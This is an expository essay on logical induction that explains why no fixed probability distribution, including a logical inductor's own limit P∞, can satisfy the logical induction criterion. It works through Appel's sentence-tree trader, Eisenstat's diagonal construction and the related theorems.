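# Why no constant probability distribution can be a logical inductor

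## Logical inductors and the test they must pass

A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities each day so that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount against them. In April 2018 Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor on the Agent Foundations forum (for research on the theory of rational agents), proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that probabilities that never change cannot have this property. The result surprised people because every logical inductor's probabilities converge to fixed limits, and a procedure that used those limits from the first day would never change its probabilities.

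Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the notion two years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), used it to deal with a kind of uncertainty that ordinary probability theory does not account for.

### Uncertainty about a digit of pi

Someone who knows which program a computer is running may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, in which case they have to look at the coin to settle the doubt. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, which they have never had the time to work out. They could resolve this second doubt with enough thinking, without observing the world. It is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things already known.

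Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". The laws of probability do not let a reasoner give φ the natural probability of about one in ten. Suppose φ is true. Then φ is provable, so it follows from any sentence, including "1+1=2". Whenever A implies B, the probability of B must be at least that of A, so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of φ as of "1+1=2". If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that the probability of φ must be 0.

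Probabilities for sentences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) credits Haim Gaifman with a theorem that a coherent assignment amounts to a probability measure over the models of a theory, the mathematical structures in which its axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure which model is the right one. For example, someone who accepts Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, can be unsure whether PA is consistent, since the axioms do not decide the question. But the digits of pi are the same in every model, so a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of them.

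One response is to accept this as a description of the ideal. A static account of logical uncertainty describes the single distribution that a perfect reasoner would have, and Gaifman's 1964 work is the classic example. Hutter and co-authors defined another such distribution in 2013. It has many attractive features, but Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computable procedure even approximates it. A dynamic account describes how beliefs should change as reasoning proceeds. Coherent reasoners can change their minds by adding a new axiom, such as the consistency of PA, and conditioning on it, but as Yuan points out, this is not what happens when a mathematician thinks for another week and proves something.

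A dynamic account must constrain a reasoner's beliefs along the way as well as the beliefs it ends up with. Suppose nobody has yet computed a program's output on input 7. A reasoner could be certain that the output is 0 and also certain that it is 1 until the program finishes, and still end up with coherent beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues use bets to constrain the earlier beliefs.

### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

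"Logical Induction" describes the reasoner as a person filling in an enormous spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Meanwhile, a deductive process, which is a computable procedure, outputs a finite set Dₙ of proved sentences on each day n, with D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's job is to give high probabilities to sentences well before their proofs appear.

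The columns of the spreadsheet form a market, which is a sequence of price lists, one per day. The price of a sentence is the reasoner's probability for it. A share in φ is worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so assigning φ a probability of 75% commits the reasoner to buying or selling shares in φ at 75 cents. Formally, a market is a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … of functions, where Pₙ(φ) is a rational number between 0 and 1.

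The framework uses worlds to value a share in a sentence whose truth is unknown. A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and respects the logical connectives, so that, for example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both φ and ψ are. The set of worlds plausible on day n is PC(Dₙ), where PC stands for propositional consistency.

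This requirement is deliberately weak. An equation, or a sentence that begins with a quantifier such as "for every", counts as an atom with no inner structure. A world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and an 8 can therefore stay plausible until the deductive process has output enough to rule it out. A reasoner with limited time can't see such contradictions immediately either. Proofs rule out more worlds as the days pass, and a deductive process is complete for a theory if it eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory.

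### Traders and their orders

A trader is a strategy that buys and sells shares each day, by amounts that depend on the prices so far. On day n it produces a formula for its order, and the prices up to and including that day then fix the numbers. Suppose that the order comes to three shares of φ bought at 40 cents and two shares of ψ sold at 30 cents. The trader pays 1.20 dollars, receives 0.60, and records the deal as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. In general the trade on day n has the form

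Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)),

where ξᵢ is the number of shares of φᵢ that the trader buys, with negative numbers for sales. At the day's own prices every trade is worth exactly zero. A trader gets rich only if the shares are worth more than the market thought.

The amounts ξᵢ must be continuous functions of the prices because some sentences refer to their own market price. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader should buy χ at any price below 50 cents, since χ is then true, and sell at 50 cents or above, since χ is then false. If the trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the reasoner would have no safe price to post. If the trader's order must change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. Oscar Cunningham explains in a comment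 on Yuan's post that a strategy that bets one way above 60% and the other way below must therefore move gradually from one bet to the other over some small interval around 60%.

Traders whose orders must vary continuously with prices can still exploit a mispricing. Suppose a market prices φ below its double negation by a gap of δ. A trader can buy δ shares of φ and sell δ shares of the double negation, an order that shrinks smoothly to zero as the gap closes. The shares' payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps δ² in cash. If the gap stays at 10 cents, the trader earns one cent a day forever without risk.

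### When a trader exploits the market

After n days the trader's total holdings are T₁ + … + Tₙ, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is what they are worth if W is the true world. Now collect these values for every day and for every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W ∈ PC(Dₙ) }.

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader risks a finite amount of money and its possible winnings are unlimited.

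A trader can exploit a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day by buying one share each day. After n days the trader has n shares and has spent n/2 dollars, so the holdings are worth n − n/2 = n/2 dollars in a world where the sentence is true and −n/2 dollars in a world where it is false. Let t be the day on which the deductive process first outputs "1+1=2". Worlds in which the sentence is false can be plausible only before day t, so the holdings are never worth less than −(t − 1)/2 dollars in any plausible world. From day t on, they are worth n/2 dollars in every plausible world, which grows without bound. If t is 11, the trader never stands to lose more than 5 dollars, and by day 1,000 it is up 500 dollars in every plausible world.

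The same trader fails against a sentence that the theory never decides. Worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both stay plausible forever, so the trader's possible loss grows as fast as its possible gain. To exploit the market through undecided sentences, a trader must limit its possible loss another way.

Arbitrage is one such means. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a trader who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in each. A trader who can repeat the purchase every day exploits the market, even though no share ever pays out.

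The definition is even more favorable to traders than this example suggests. One plausible world is enough for the value to count as high. That world need not be the real one, the market may assign it a very low probability, and it can be a different world on a different day. Suppose an undecidable sentence sells for one cent. A trader who spends a dollar on it owns 100 shares, and the set of values then contains +99 as well as −1. The trader will never collect the 99 dollars, but they still count, and Appel's trader relies on gains of this kind.

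### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if some program writes out its order formula for day n in time polynomial in n. The choice of polynomial time is largely a convenience. With a tighter limit on the traders, markets that are easier to compute would qualify, but they would detect fewer patterns.

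The criterion weakens an old standard. Ramsey and de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. This standard is unworkable for logical questions because, as Eells noted in 1990, a bookie who knows one logical fact the reasoner doesn't can arrange a sure loss. The logical induction criterion allows a single loss of this kind. A reasoner fails it only if an efficient program can find a betting strategy whose possible gains are unlimited but whose possible losses are limited.

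The criterion applies to an entire infinite history of prices and contains no rule for getting from today's prices to tomorrow's. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the same work, concedes that the mechanism by which its own inductor updates is "not very transparent". The account is about beliefs that develop over time, but nothing in the wording of the criterion says that the prices have to move.

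The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. The construction combines the traders into a single "trading firm", which includes more of them each day. Because every order is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the firm would make no trades, and the algorithm searches for rational prices that come close enough. These prices prevent the firm from exploiting the market. If any efficient trader could exploit it, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can. The algorithm is far too slow to use, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but its purpose is to show that the criterion can be met.

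### Where the prices end up

Appel's problem arises from two consequences of the criterion. By the Convergence theorem, a logical inductor's prices Pₙ(φ) for every sentence φ approach a limit, written P∞(φ). If the prices kept swinging forever between a lower and a higher level, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one. The trader would gain at least the difference on every swing while never having more than one share at stake.

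The Limit Coherence theorem shows that the limit distribution, P∞, is also coherent if the theory behind the deductive process is consistent. If a theorem had a limiting price below 1, a trader could wait for its proof and then buy a share every day at a discount. Suppose instead that the theory rules out φ and ψ both being true. If the limiting price of "φ or ψ" differed from the sum of the limiting prices of φ and ψ, a trader could repeatedly buy whichever side was cheaper and sell the other.

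P∞ is therefore the sort of object that a static account describes, and we can ask how it would do as a market that posts the same prices every day from day 1. A market's prices must be computable and rational, which the limits need not be, but the definition of exploitation covers any sequence of valuations. Under a coherent distribution, the price of a portfolio is the average of its values over all the worlds consistent with the theory, so no trade at those prices can make money in every one of them. Any trader that exploits P∞ must gain in some worlds and lose in others.

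## The proof: a trader that beats any fixed prices

Appel's proof covers two cases. If the fixed prices break the laws of probability, a trader can make money in every plausible world. If they obey those laws, as P∞ does, no trader can do that, so Appel uses a trader that can lose at most one dollar but has no limit on its possible winnings. Here V(φ) is the fixed price of φ, and we assume that the theory behind the deductive process is consistent.

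### Prices that break the laws of probability

The traders that force P∞ to be coherent also exploit an incoherent V, without having to wait for its prices to settle. Suppose the theory rules out φ and ψ both being true, but V prices φ at 30 cents, ψ at 40 cents and "φ or ψ" at 60 cents. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where both are true, a trader can buy one share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day, keeping the ten-cent difference.

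For a theory such as PA, this is enough to defeat every computable list of fixed prices. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives the reason in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* (2015), a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a program could compute coherent prices for PA. We could run the program on any sentence until its output was precise enough to exclude either 0 or 1. Theorems have price 1 and refutable sentences have price 0, so this would sort all sentences into two groups, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. Computability theory shows that no program can do this. So the rest of the proof matters for prices like P∞, which are coherent but not computable, and for computable prices over simpler theories.

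### A cheap sentence at every level

Appel uses a sentence tree against coherent prices. The tree describes an infinite string of bits that the theory leaves completely open. Level m has one sentence for each possible value of the first m bits. At level 2, for example, the four sentences say that the string begins with 00, 01, 10 and 11. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, and the theory does not settle which.

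Level m has 2ᵐ sentences, and coherent prices for them must add up to $1, so at least one sentence costs no more than 2⁻ᵐ dollars. At level 10 there are 1,024 sentences, and at least one costs less than a tenth of a cent.

The trader doesn't need to know which sentence is the cheap one. It works through the tree level by level, one sentence a day. Let φₙ be the sentence for day n. On that day the trader sells all the shares it bought the day before and spends one dollar on shares of φₙ. Because prices never change, the sale brings back exactly the dollar that the shares cost. At the end of day n the trader is therefore one dollar out of pocket, however long it has been trading, and it owns 1/V(φₙ) shares of φₙ. Its holdings are worth

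1/V(φₙ) − 1 dollars if φₙ is true, and −1 dollar if φₙ is false.

The value of the trader's holdings is never below −1 dollars. When the trader reaches the cheapest sentence at level m, it gets at least 2ᵐ shares for its dollar. In a world where that sentence is true, the holdings are worth at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars. Such a world is always plausible, because the theory does not determine the bits. Since the tree has infinitely many levels, the values have no upper bound, and the trader exploits V.

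Appel shows that these gains can all come from one world, although the definition of exploitation would allow a different world at each level. Consider the path that starts at the top of the tree and always moves to the cheaper of the two continuations. Their prices add up to the price of the string they extend, so the price at least halves with each step. Every finite stretch of this path is consistent with the theory, so the whole path is too. In a world whose bits follow this path, the trader's holdings reach at least 2ᵐ − 1 dollars once at every level m.

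### Fair coins

Let the bits be the flips of a fair coin, with 1 for heads, and let b₁, b₂, … be the sentences "the first flip is heads", "the second flip is heads" and so on. The theory has no axioms. The price of a sentence is the fraction of possible outcomes, for the flips it mentions, that make it true. So b₁ costs 50 cents, "b₁ and b₂" costs 25 cents and "b₁ or b₂" costs 75 cents. These prices are coherent, and they are rational numbers that are easy to compute, so posting them every day gives a market in the strict sense.

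Level m covers days 2ᵐ − 1 to 2ᵐ⁺¹ − 2. Suppose the trader takes the strings at each level in numerical order, so the string of all ones comes last. The first six days go as follows.

| Day | String bought | Price of a share | Shares | Value if every flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 cents | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 cents | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 00 | 25 cents | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 01 | 25 cents | 4 | −1 |
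| 5 | 10 | 25 cents | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 11 | 25 cents | 4 | +3 |

In the same world, the value is 7 dollars on day 14, −1 dollar on days 15 through 29, and 15 dollars on day 30. On the last day of each level, the value peaks at half the number of days so far, so it reaches 1,023 dollars on day 2,046 and returns to −1 dollar the next day.

Every world, not just the all-heads one, makes one sentence true at each level, so the trader has one good day per level whichever world is the true one. The trader uses no information about the coin. On a day in level m, it has one chance in 2ᵐ of being up 2ᵐ − 1 dollars and is otherwise down one dollar, so its expected profit is zero. It exploits the market only because the criterion counts the best plausible world, however improbable.

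### Finding a tree in arithmetic

In arithmetic, Appel takes the open bits from consistency statements. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove the sentence Con(PA), which says that PA is consistent. The stronger theory PA+Con(PA) cannot prove its own consistency either, and the same holds each time we add the latest theory's consistency statement as a new axiom. Each bit records whether one of these statements is true.

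Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on Appel's post that some of the resulting strings do not correspond to any world. PA is part of PA+Con(PA), so Con(PA+Con(PA)) implies Con(PA). A string that begins with 01 would require PA to be inconsistent and PA+Con(PA) to be consistent, which PA refutes.

Each statement in the series implies all the earlier ones, so every possible string is a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. Only m + 1 of the 2ᵐ strings at level m have this form. Coherent prices are zero on all the others, so the sentence with the lowest price may well be false in every world.

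Appel's conclusion still holds, although the growth is slower. The prices of the m + 1 remaining sentences still add up to 1, so one of them costs at most 1/(m + 1), and the trader's best value at level m is at least m dollars. (This assumes that PA proves no falsehoods, so that all m + 1 sentences are open.) The claim about a single world fails, because P∞ gives a positive probability to the string of all ones and to each string that switches to zeros at some point. The trader's value against P∞ is therefore bounded in each of these worlds, and it grows without limit only if we keep moving from one world to the next.

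Eisenstat's remedy is a tree of sentences that "all diagonalize against themselves". *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* has a construction of this sort, which Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat used to define a probability distribution about whose behavior the underlying theory could prove very little. A version for bits works like this:

1. Let bit k be 1 if a certain program prints a 1 in place k, and 0 otherwise, including when the program prints nothing.
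2. The program searches through all the proofs of PA, in order, for a proof that these bits do not begin with some particular string.
3. If it finds one, it prints that very string and stops.

Suppose PA could rule out some string. The program would then find the first such proof and print the string it rules out. PA can verify any finite computation, so it would also prove that the bits begin with that string, and PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it rules out no string, and all 2ᵐ sentences at level m are open. The program in fact searches forever and every bit is 0, but PA can't prove this.

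If we may extend the language, we can build a simpler tree by adding new symbols b₁, b₂, … that, like the coin flips, no axiom mentions. Garrabrant and colleagues do this for another purpose, to show that P∞ can predict sequences of bits. They write the string 01101 as "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅". Since the axioms don't mention these symbols, every string is compatible with everything the theory proves. Eisenstat's tree is harder to construct, but it needs only the language of arithmetic.

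### Making the orders legal

The trader still breaks the rule that an order must be continuous at every price from 0 to 1. It orders 1/V(φₙ) shares, a number that grows without limit as the price approaches zero, and at a price of zero no number of shares costs a dollar. The problem can arise even with coherent prices, which may be zero for a sentence that the theory neither proves nor disproves. Appel's post mentions buying "a very large number of shares" instead of a dollar's worth, but does not give a formula.

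A cap on the order is enough. On day n, let the trader buy

ξₙ = 1/max(2⁻ⁿ, Pₙ(φₙ)) shares of φₙ.

When the price is at least 2⁻ⁿ, this order buys a dollar's worth of shares, as before. At lower prices, the trader buys 2ⁿ shares for less than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues let traders build their formulas from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximums and a "safe reciprocation" function, 1/max(1, x), whose denominator is never below 1. The order can then be written as 2ⁿ/max(1, 2ⁿ·Pₙ(φₙ)). A program can write this out quickly, since 2ⁿ has only n + 1 binary digits and the string for day n has about log₂ n bits.

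Including the sale of the previous day's shares, the full trade on day n is

Tₙ = ξₙ·(φₙ − Pₙ(φₙ)) − ξₙ₋₁·(φₙ₋₁ − Pₙ(φₙ₋₁)), with ξ₀ = 0.

If the prices are V every day, each sale exactly cancels the purchase of the day before. Only the last purchase remains:

T₁ + … + Tₙ = ξₙ·(φₙ − V(φₙ)).

These shares cost ξₙ·V(φₙ), which is at most one dollar, so the value of the trade is never below −1. Let φₙ be the cheapest sentence at level m. Its price is at most 2⁻ᵐ, and so is 2⁻ⁿ because n is at least m, so the trader buys at least 2ᵐ shares. If φₙ is true, the trade is worth ξₙ·(1 − V(φₙ)), which is at least 2ᵐ·(1 − 2⁻ᵐ) = 2ᵐ − 1 dollars, the same bound as before.

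The cap never applies in the coin market, so it doesn't change the figures in the table. It does apply if V is certain that every flip will be heads. In that case, the trader receives 536,870,912 free shares on day 29 in the sentence that the first four flips are heads, heads, heads, tails.

The calculation doesn't assume that V is rational or computable, so it applies to P∞. It also uses the same trader for every coherent V.

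### How much the theory must leave open

Appel writes that, by the incompleteness theorem, every deductive process for a consistent theory has something like the sentence tree. But the theorem applies only to theories that can express enough arithmetic, while the logical induction criterion applies to any deductive process.

If a theory's axioms declare every atomic sentence true, only one world is consistent with it. Let V be the truth assignment of that world, so that every price is 0 or 1. On day n, let the deductive process output every atomic sentence of at most 2ⁿ characters. An efficient trader can write only polynomially many characters on day n, and 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any polynomial. So from some day on, the deductive process has already output every atomic sentence in the trader's orders, and all plausible worlds agree with V about everything the trader has bought or sold. Every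 trade at V's prices is worth zero in V, so the trader's holdings are worth exactly zero. The finitely many earlier days can't make the set of possible values of the holdings unbounded. No efficient trader exploits V, so this constant distribution is a logical inductor.

The speed of the deductive process matters here. Suppose it outputs only one atomic sentence a day, in the order a₁, a₂, a₃, …. On day n a trader can take n shares of "not aₙ₊₁", which are free because V prices that sentence at zero. A world where aₙ₊₁ is false is still plausible that day, and the trader's holdings are worth n dollars in that world. The trader risks nothing and its possible winnings are unlimited, so it exploits V even though V is correct about every sentence.

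Suppose the deductive process is again the fast one, but the theory leaves k of the atomic sentences open, and we price those like fair coins. From some day on, a trader's holdings have at most 2ᵏ different values across the plausible worlds, one for each outcome of the k coins. These values average zero because the prices are fair, so if none is below −1, none can be above 2ᵏ − 1. A trader who risks a dollar can therefore win at most a dollar with one open coin and at most 1,023 dollars with ten, the amount Appel's trader makes on its best day at level 10. Fixed prices can thus meet the criterion with any finite number of open coins, but with infinitely many there is no limit on what a trader can win.

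## Why a logical inductor's prices must keep moving

Appel's trader exploits any coherent list of fixed prices, including P∞, the limits that a logical inductor's own prices approach. Suppose an oracle told a reasoner all these limits on the first day, and the reasoner posted them as its prices every day from then on. A trader who risked one dollar against this reasoner would have no limit on its possible winnings. No efficient trader can do this to the inductor, whose prices only approach these limits over infinitely many days.

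Over PA, posting P∞ every day also fails for the trivial reason that no program can compute P∞, and Garrabrant and colleagues require a market's prices to be computable. Their definition of exploitation does not have this requirement, so Appel's result is still informative.

Over PA, a trader can also exploit P∞ without a sentence tree, by taking free shares in refutable sentences that the deductive process has not yet refuted. With the standard process, on day n it can take n shares of a false equation more than n characters long. This works because P∞ assigns these sentences probability 0 before the deductive process refutes them. Appel's trader does not need P∞ to be ahead of the deductive process, because the sentences it buys are never decided. It therefore exploits P∞ even over a theory with no axioms, where P∞ has no such lead.

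### Patterns that fixed prices miss

For computable prices, the result was already implicit in the 2016 paper. By its Uniform Non-Dogmatism theorem, if a program can print a list of sentences that are jointly consistent with the theory, then there is a positive number ε such that every sentence on the list has a limiting price of at least ε.

Suppose that a program computes coherent prices V for a theory with a sentence tree, as in the coin market, and that a logical inductor posts V every day. Its limiting prices are then also V. At each step down the tree, a program can compute the prices of the two branches and take the lower-priced one. The price along this path falls to zero, so it eventually drops below any ε > 0. This contradicts the theorem, so a logical inductor can't post V every day.

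The theorem's proof uses a family of traders who buy and hold. The k-th trader buys at most k + 1 shares of sentences on the list, and only at prices below 1/(k + 1), so it never spends more than a dollar. If the prices on the list had no positive lower bound, each trader would eventually buy its full quota. In a world where the whole list is true, the k-th trader's holdings would be worth at least k dollars. A single trader can get unlimited winnings from a limited stake by running a copy of trader number j·2ʲ at 1/2ʲ of full size for every j. The stakes add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, but the j-th copy alone can win j dollars.

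These traders have to know which path to bet on. A trader that does not know could hold a dollar's worth of every sentence at a level, but at level 10 this would cost 1,024 dollars. Appel's trader instead sells each purchase to pay for the next, so it can try every path with the same dollar, provided that it gets the dollar back each time.

A logical inductor reaches P∞ by moving its prices, and the buy-and-hold traders cannot exploit P∞. If the bits are new symbols that no axiom mentions, P∞ gives a positive probability to the string of all ones, to the binary digits of pi and to every other infinite string that a program can print. Suppose the limiting price of "the first m bits are all ones" never falls below one cent, however large m is. Then the trader never owns more than 100 shares of any of these sentences, and in the all-ones world it is never up more than 99 dollars. The trader's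 winnings are limited for the same reason in every world whose bits a program can print. But the price of the path that always takes the cheaper branch under P∞ still falls to zero, so no program can print that path, and the trader's winnings in that world are unlimited.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* describes such a world as having "no finite description". This is slightly too strong. No program lists the world's bits, but "always take the branch with the lower limiting price under this algorithm" is a finite description of it.

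Computable fixed prices and P∞ fail for different reasons. Any coherent list of prices that a program can compute misses some pattern, in that there is a computable string whose probability goes to zero under the list but stays positive under P∞. A logical inductor that posts such a list today has to correct it later, and this correction is ordinary learning. P∞ leaves no such patterns to learn, but prices fixed at P∞ still aren't a logical inductor.

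### What resale costs the trader

A logical inductor defeats Appel's trader by changing the prices between its purchases and its sales. Suppose the trader spends its dollar on 16 shares at 1/16 of a dollar each, and the next day's price is 1/32. The sale brings in 50 cents, so the trader has to add another 50 cents before it can buy another dollar's worth of shares. If this happens 200 times, the trader has lost 100 dollars.

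Much smaller movements have the same effect if they happen often enough. If the trader owns 1,024 shares that cost 1/1,024 of a dollar each, a 1% fall lowers the share price by about a thousandth of a cent but costs the trader a full cent. Losing a cent a day adds up to 10 dollars in 1,000 days, and eventually to more than any budget. If the trader quits after losing some fixed amount, it trades on only finitely many days, so its possible winnings are limited too.

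The prices move because the market responds to the trader's orders. If Appel's trader were the only one in the market, the market could make sure that it can't gain in any world by pricing φₙ at a dollar on the day the trader buys it and at zero the next day, when the trader sells. The trader would then lose a dollar every day. In a real inductor, other traders would sell φₙ at such a high price, so the rise and fall should be smaller.

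To see how much movement is necessary, we can redo the earlier calculation with changing prices. The trader's holdings after day n are now

T₁ + … + Tₙ = ξₙ·(φₙ − Pₙ(φₙ)) + Rₙ,

where Rₙ is the total that it has gained or lost on resale:

Rₙ = ξ₁·(P₂(φ₁) − P₁(φ₁)) + … + ξₙ₋₁·(Pₙ(φₙ₋₁) − Pₙ₋₁(φₙ₋₁)).

Rₙ is zero when prices are fixed, but in a logical inductor it must eventually fall below every bound. Neither Appel's post nor the 2016 paper states this, but it follows from the formula if every sentence in the tree stays open.

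Suppose Rₙ never fell below −B dollars. The last purchase costs at most a dollar, so the trader's holdings would never be worth less than −B − 1 dollars. In a world where φₙ is true, they would be worth at least ξₙ − 1 − B dollars. If the trader kept finding cheaper and cheaper sentences, ξₙ would have no upper bound, and the trader would exploit the market.

The remaining possibility is that, from some day on, Pₙ(φₙ) is always at least some fixed ε > 0. Another trader can then sell one share of φₙ on each day n. Over each complete level m after that day, it collects at least ε·2ᵐ dollars and owes at most one dollar, because only one sentence at each level can be true. Its profits grow without limit in every plausible world, so this trader exploits the market.

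For a logical inductor, losses on resale must exceed gains by more than any fixed amount. The relative price changes |Pₙ₊₁(φₙ) − Pₙ(φₙ)|/Pₙ(φₙ) must therefore add up to infinity. If their sum were finite, Rₙ would be bounded and one of the two traders would win.

### Prices that settle one at a time

For theories with a full sentence tree, a logical inductor cannot change its prices only in the early days and then stop. This follows from Garrabrant and colleagues' Closure under Finite Perturbations theorem, which states that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. The proof takes a trader that exploits one market and builds a copy for the other. The copy has the first market's early prices written into its program, so it places the same orders, and the values of the two traders' holdings never differ by more than a fixed amount.

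Suppose an inductor's prices stopped changing on day N. Replacing the earlier price lists with the list for day N would make the market constant and change only finitely many days. Every constant market over such a theory has a trader that exploits it, so the original market wasn't a logical inductor.

The theorem is about markets, which are computable, but the formula for Rₙ also covers a reasoner who follows an inductor for a million days and then switches to P∞. From the day after the switch, the trader gets back exactly what it paid for each purchase, so Rₙ stops changing. Any losses from the first million days are finite, while the trader's possible winnings afterwards are unbounded. Replacing an inductor's prices with their limits therefore lets an efficient trader exploit the reasoner, which none could do before the change.

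The same theorem shows that the criterion sets no deadline for any price change. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could ruin an inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to zero, and it would still be an inductor. An inductor could likewise post identical prices for its first million days, as long as its prices eventually start changing and never stop permanently.

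This is consistent with the Convergence theorem, which applies to each sentence separately. For every sentence and every margin of error, there is a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of its limit, but no single day works for all sentences.

Over PA, on every day there is a sentence, provable or refutable, whose price is at least 50 cents from its limit. Suppose instead that on some day N every price were within 50 cents of its limit. Then every theorem would cost more than 50 cents and every refutable sentence less. Because a program computes the prices for day N, it could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do. The gap is easy to see in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, because each day's list gives a nonzero price to only finitely many sentences, so infinitely many theorems still have a price of zero.

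Price movements on the sentence tree can be much smaller. Consider the sentences "the first zero is at place n", for n = 1, 2, 3, .... At most one of them is true, so their limiting prices shrink toward zero as n grows. By the paper's Persistence of Knowledge theorem, the price of the n-th sentence is close to zero on day n and stays close to zero afterward, with a margin that shrinks as n grows. But the theorem limits price changes in cents, not in proportion to the price. It allows a price to fall from 1/1,024 to 1/2,048 of a dollar, which costs a trader with a dollar's worth of shares 50 cents.

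### The path and the endpoint

The natural way to make a static account of logical uncertainty dynamic is to condition a coherent distribution each day on what the deductive process has output, but this doesn't always change the prices. Over a theory with no axioms, the deductive process outputs only tautologies, such as "b₁ or not b₁". A coherent distribution already gives these probability 1, so conditioning on them changes nothing. The reasoner posts the same prices every day, and Appel's trader exploits them.

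Adding axioms does not necessarily help. Suppose the theory has axioms about numbers, and the starting distribution treats the bits as fair coins independent of everything the axioms mention. The reasoner's beliefs about numbers then change as axioms arrive, but the prices in the tree stay the same.

A constant distribution conditioned on more and more axioms fails to be a logical inductor because its unconditioned probabilities never change, not because of the conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor over an empty theory on the axioms of PA, adding one axiom each day, gives a logical inductor over PA. In that case, the unconditioned prices change too.

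A dynamic account has to explain price changes that don't come from new proofs. Yuan presented logical induction as a framework for updating "based solely on proving more statements", which describes how an inductor's beliefs about the digits of pi change. But no proof ever bears on bits that the axioms don't mention, and their prices have to keep changing too. Some of this movement comes from discovering programs that could have produced the bits. The example of P∞ shows that the criterion requires movement even from a reasoner with no such discoveries left to make.

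Work on the subject has often separated the choice of a static ideal, called a logical prior, from the problem of predicting slow computations with fast ones. A reasoner can satisfy the logical induction criterion while getting arbitrarily close to P∞ on every sentence, even though P∞ itself fails the criterion. We therefore can't connect the two problems by treating a reasoner with limited time as computing better and better approximations to the prior, with beliefs that are good insofar as they are close to it.

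The criterion requires an inductor's limiting prices, P∞, to be coherent and not to rule out any consistent list of sentences that a program can print. But the criterion applies to the whole history of prices, and meeting these requirements in the limit is not enough to satisfy it.

The criterion grew out of an attempt to find one algorithm that gives good probabilities both along the way and in the limit. In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls proposing a "Benford test" in 2014. A reasoner passes if it gives the right probabilities to sentences whose truth looks random to any fast algorithm. A standard example is whether the first digit of an enormous, hard-to-compute number is 1. The test is named after Benford's law, under which the first digit of many naturally occurring numbers is 1 about 30% of the time. Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed in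 March 2015, but soon noticed that its probability for a single sentence did not obviously converge. Another algorithm, based on a prior that Abram Demski had proposed, converged to a coherent distribution. Garrabrant then set out to find a single algorithm that would both pass the test and converge to a coherent distribution.

Garrabrant found the solution on a walk to work in February 2016. He noticed that one kind of gambler could profit from a market that failed the Benford test, and another kind from a market without a coherent limit. A single condition, that no gambler with finite starting wealth can reach infinite returns, would exclude both kinds of market. Jessica Taylor suggested making the gamblers' bets continuous, and she and Garrabrant had the core of the theory that day.

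P∞ does well by the standards that led to this condition. It is coherent, and it gives the correct answer to each question about a first digit instead of a probability of 30%. A gambler can't make money from it by waiting for those bets to pay out or by looking for inconsistent prices. Appel's trader is a third kind of gambler, who gains from bets that never pay out. The condition Garrabrant found excludes this trader too, and Appel concludes that it restricts "the dance of the traders as they approach the limit" rather than the limit itself.

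## Is the criterion too strong?

Appel thinks the logical induction criterion is too strong. According to *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, it combines two conditions, and only the second is at fault. The first, a no-arbitrage condition, requires that no trader can make unlimited gains in every possible world. The second, an "Occam" condition, requires that the market not severely underprice a sentence that might be true. If it did, a trader could buy the sentence cheaply and make unlimited gains in some world where it is true. Appel's trader succeeds because of the second condition. Appel proposed two ways of weakening that condition, and P∞ passes only if both are applied.

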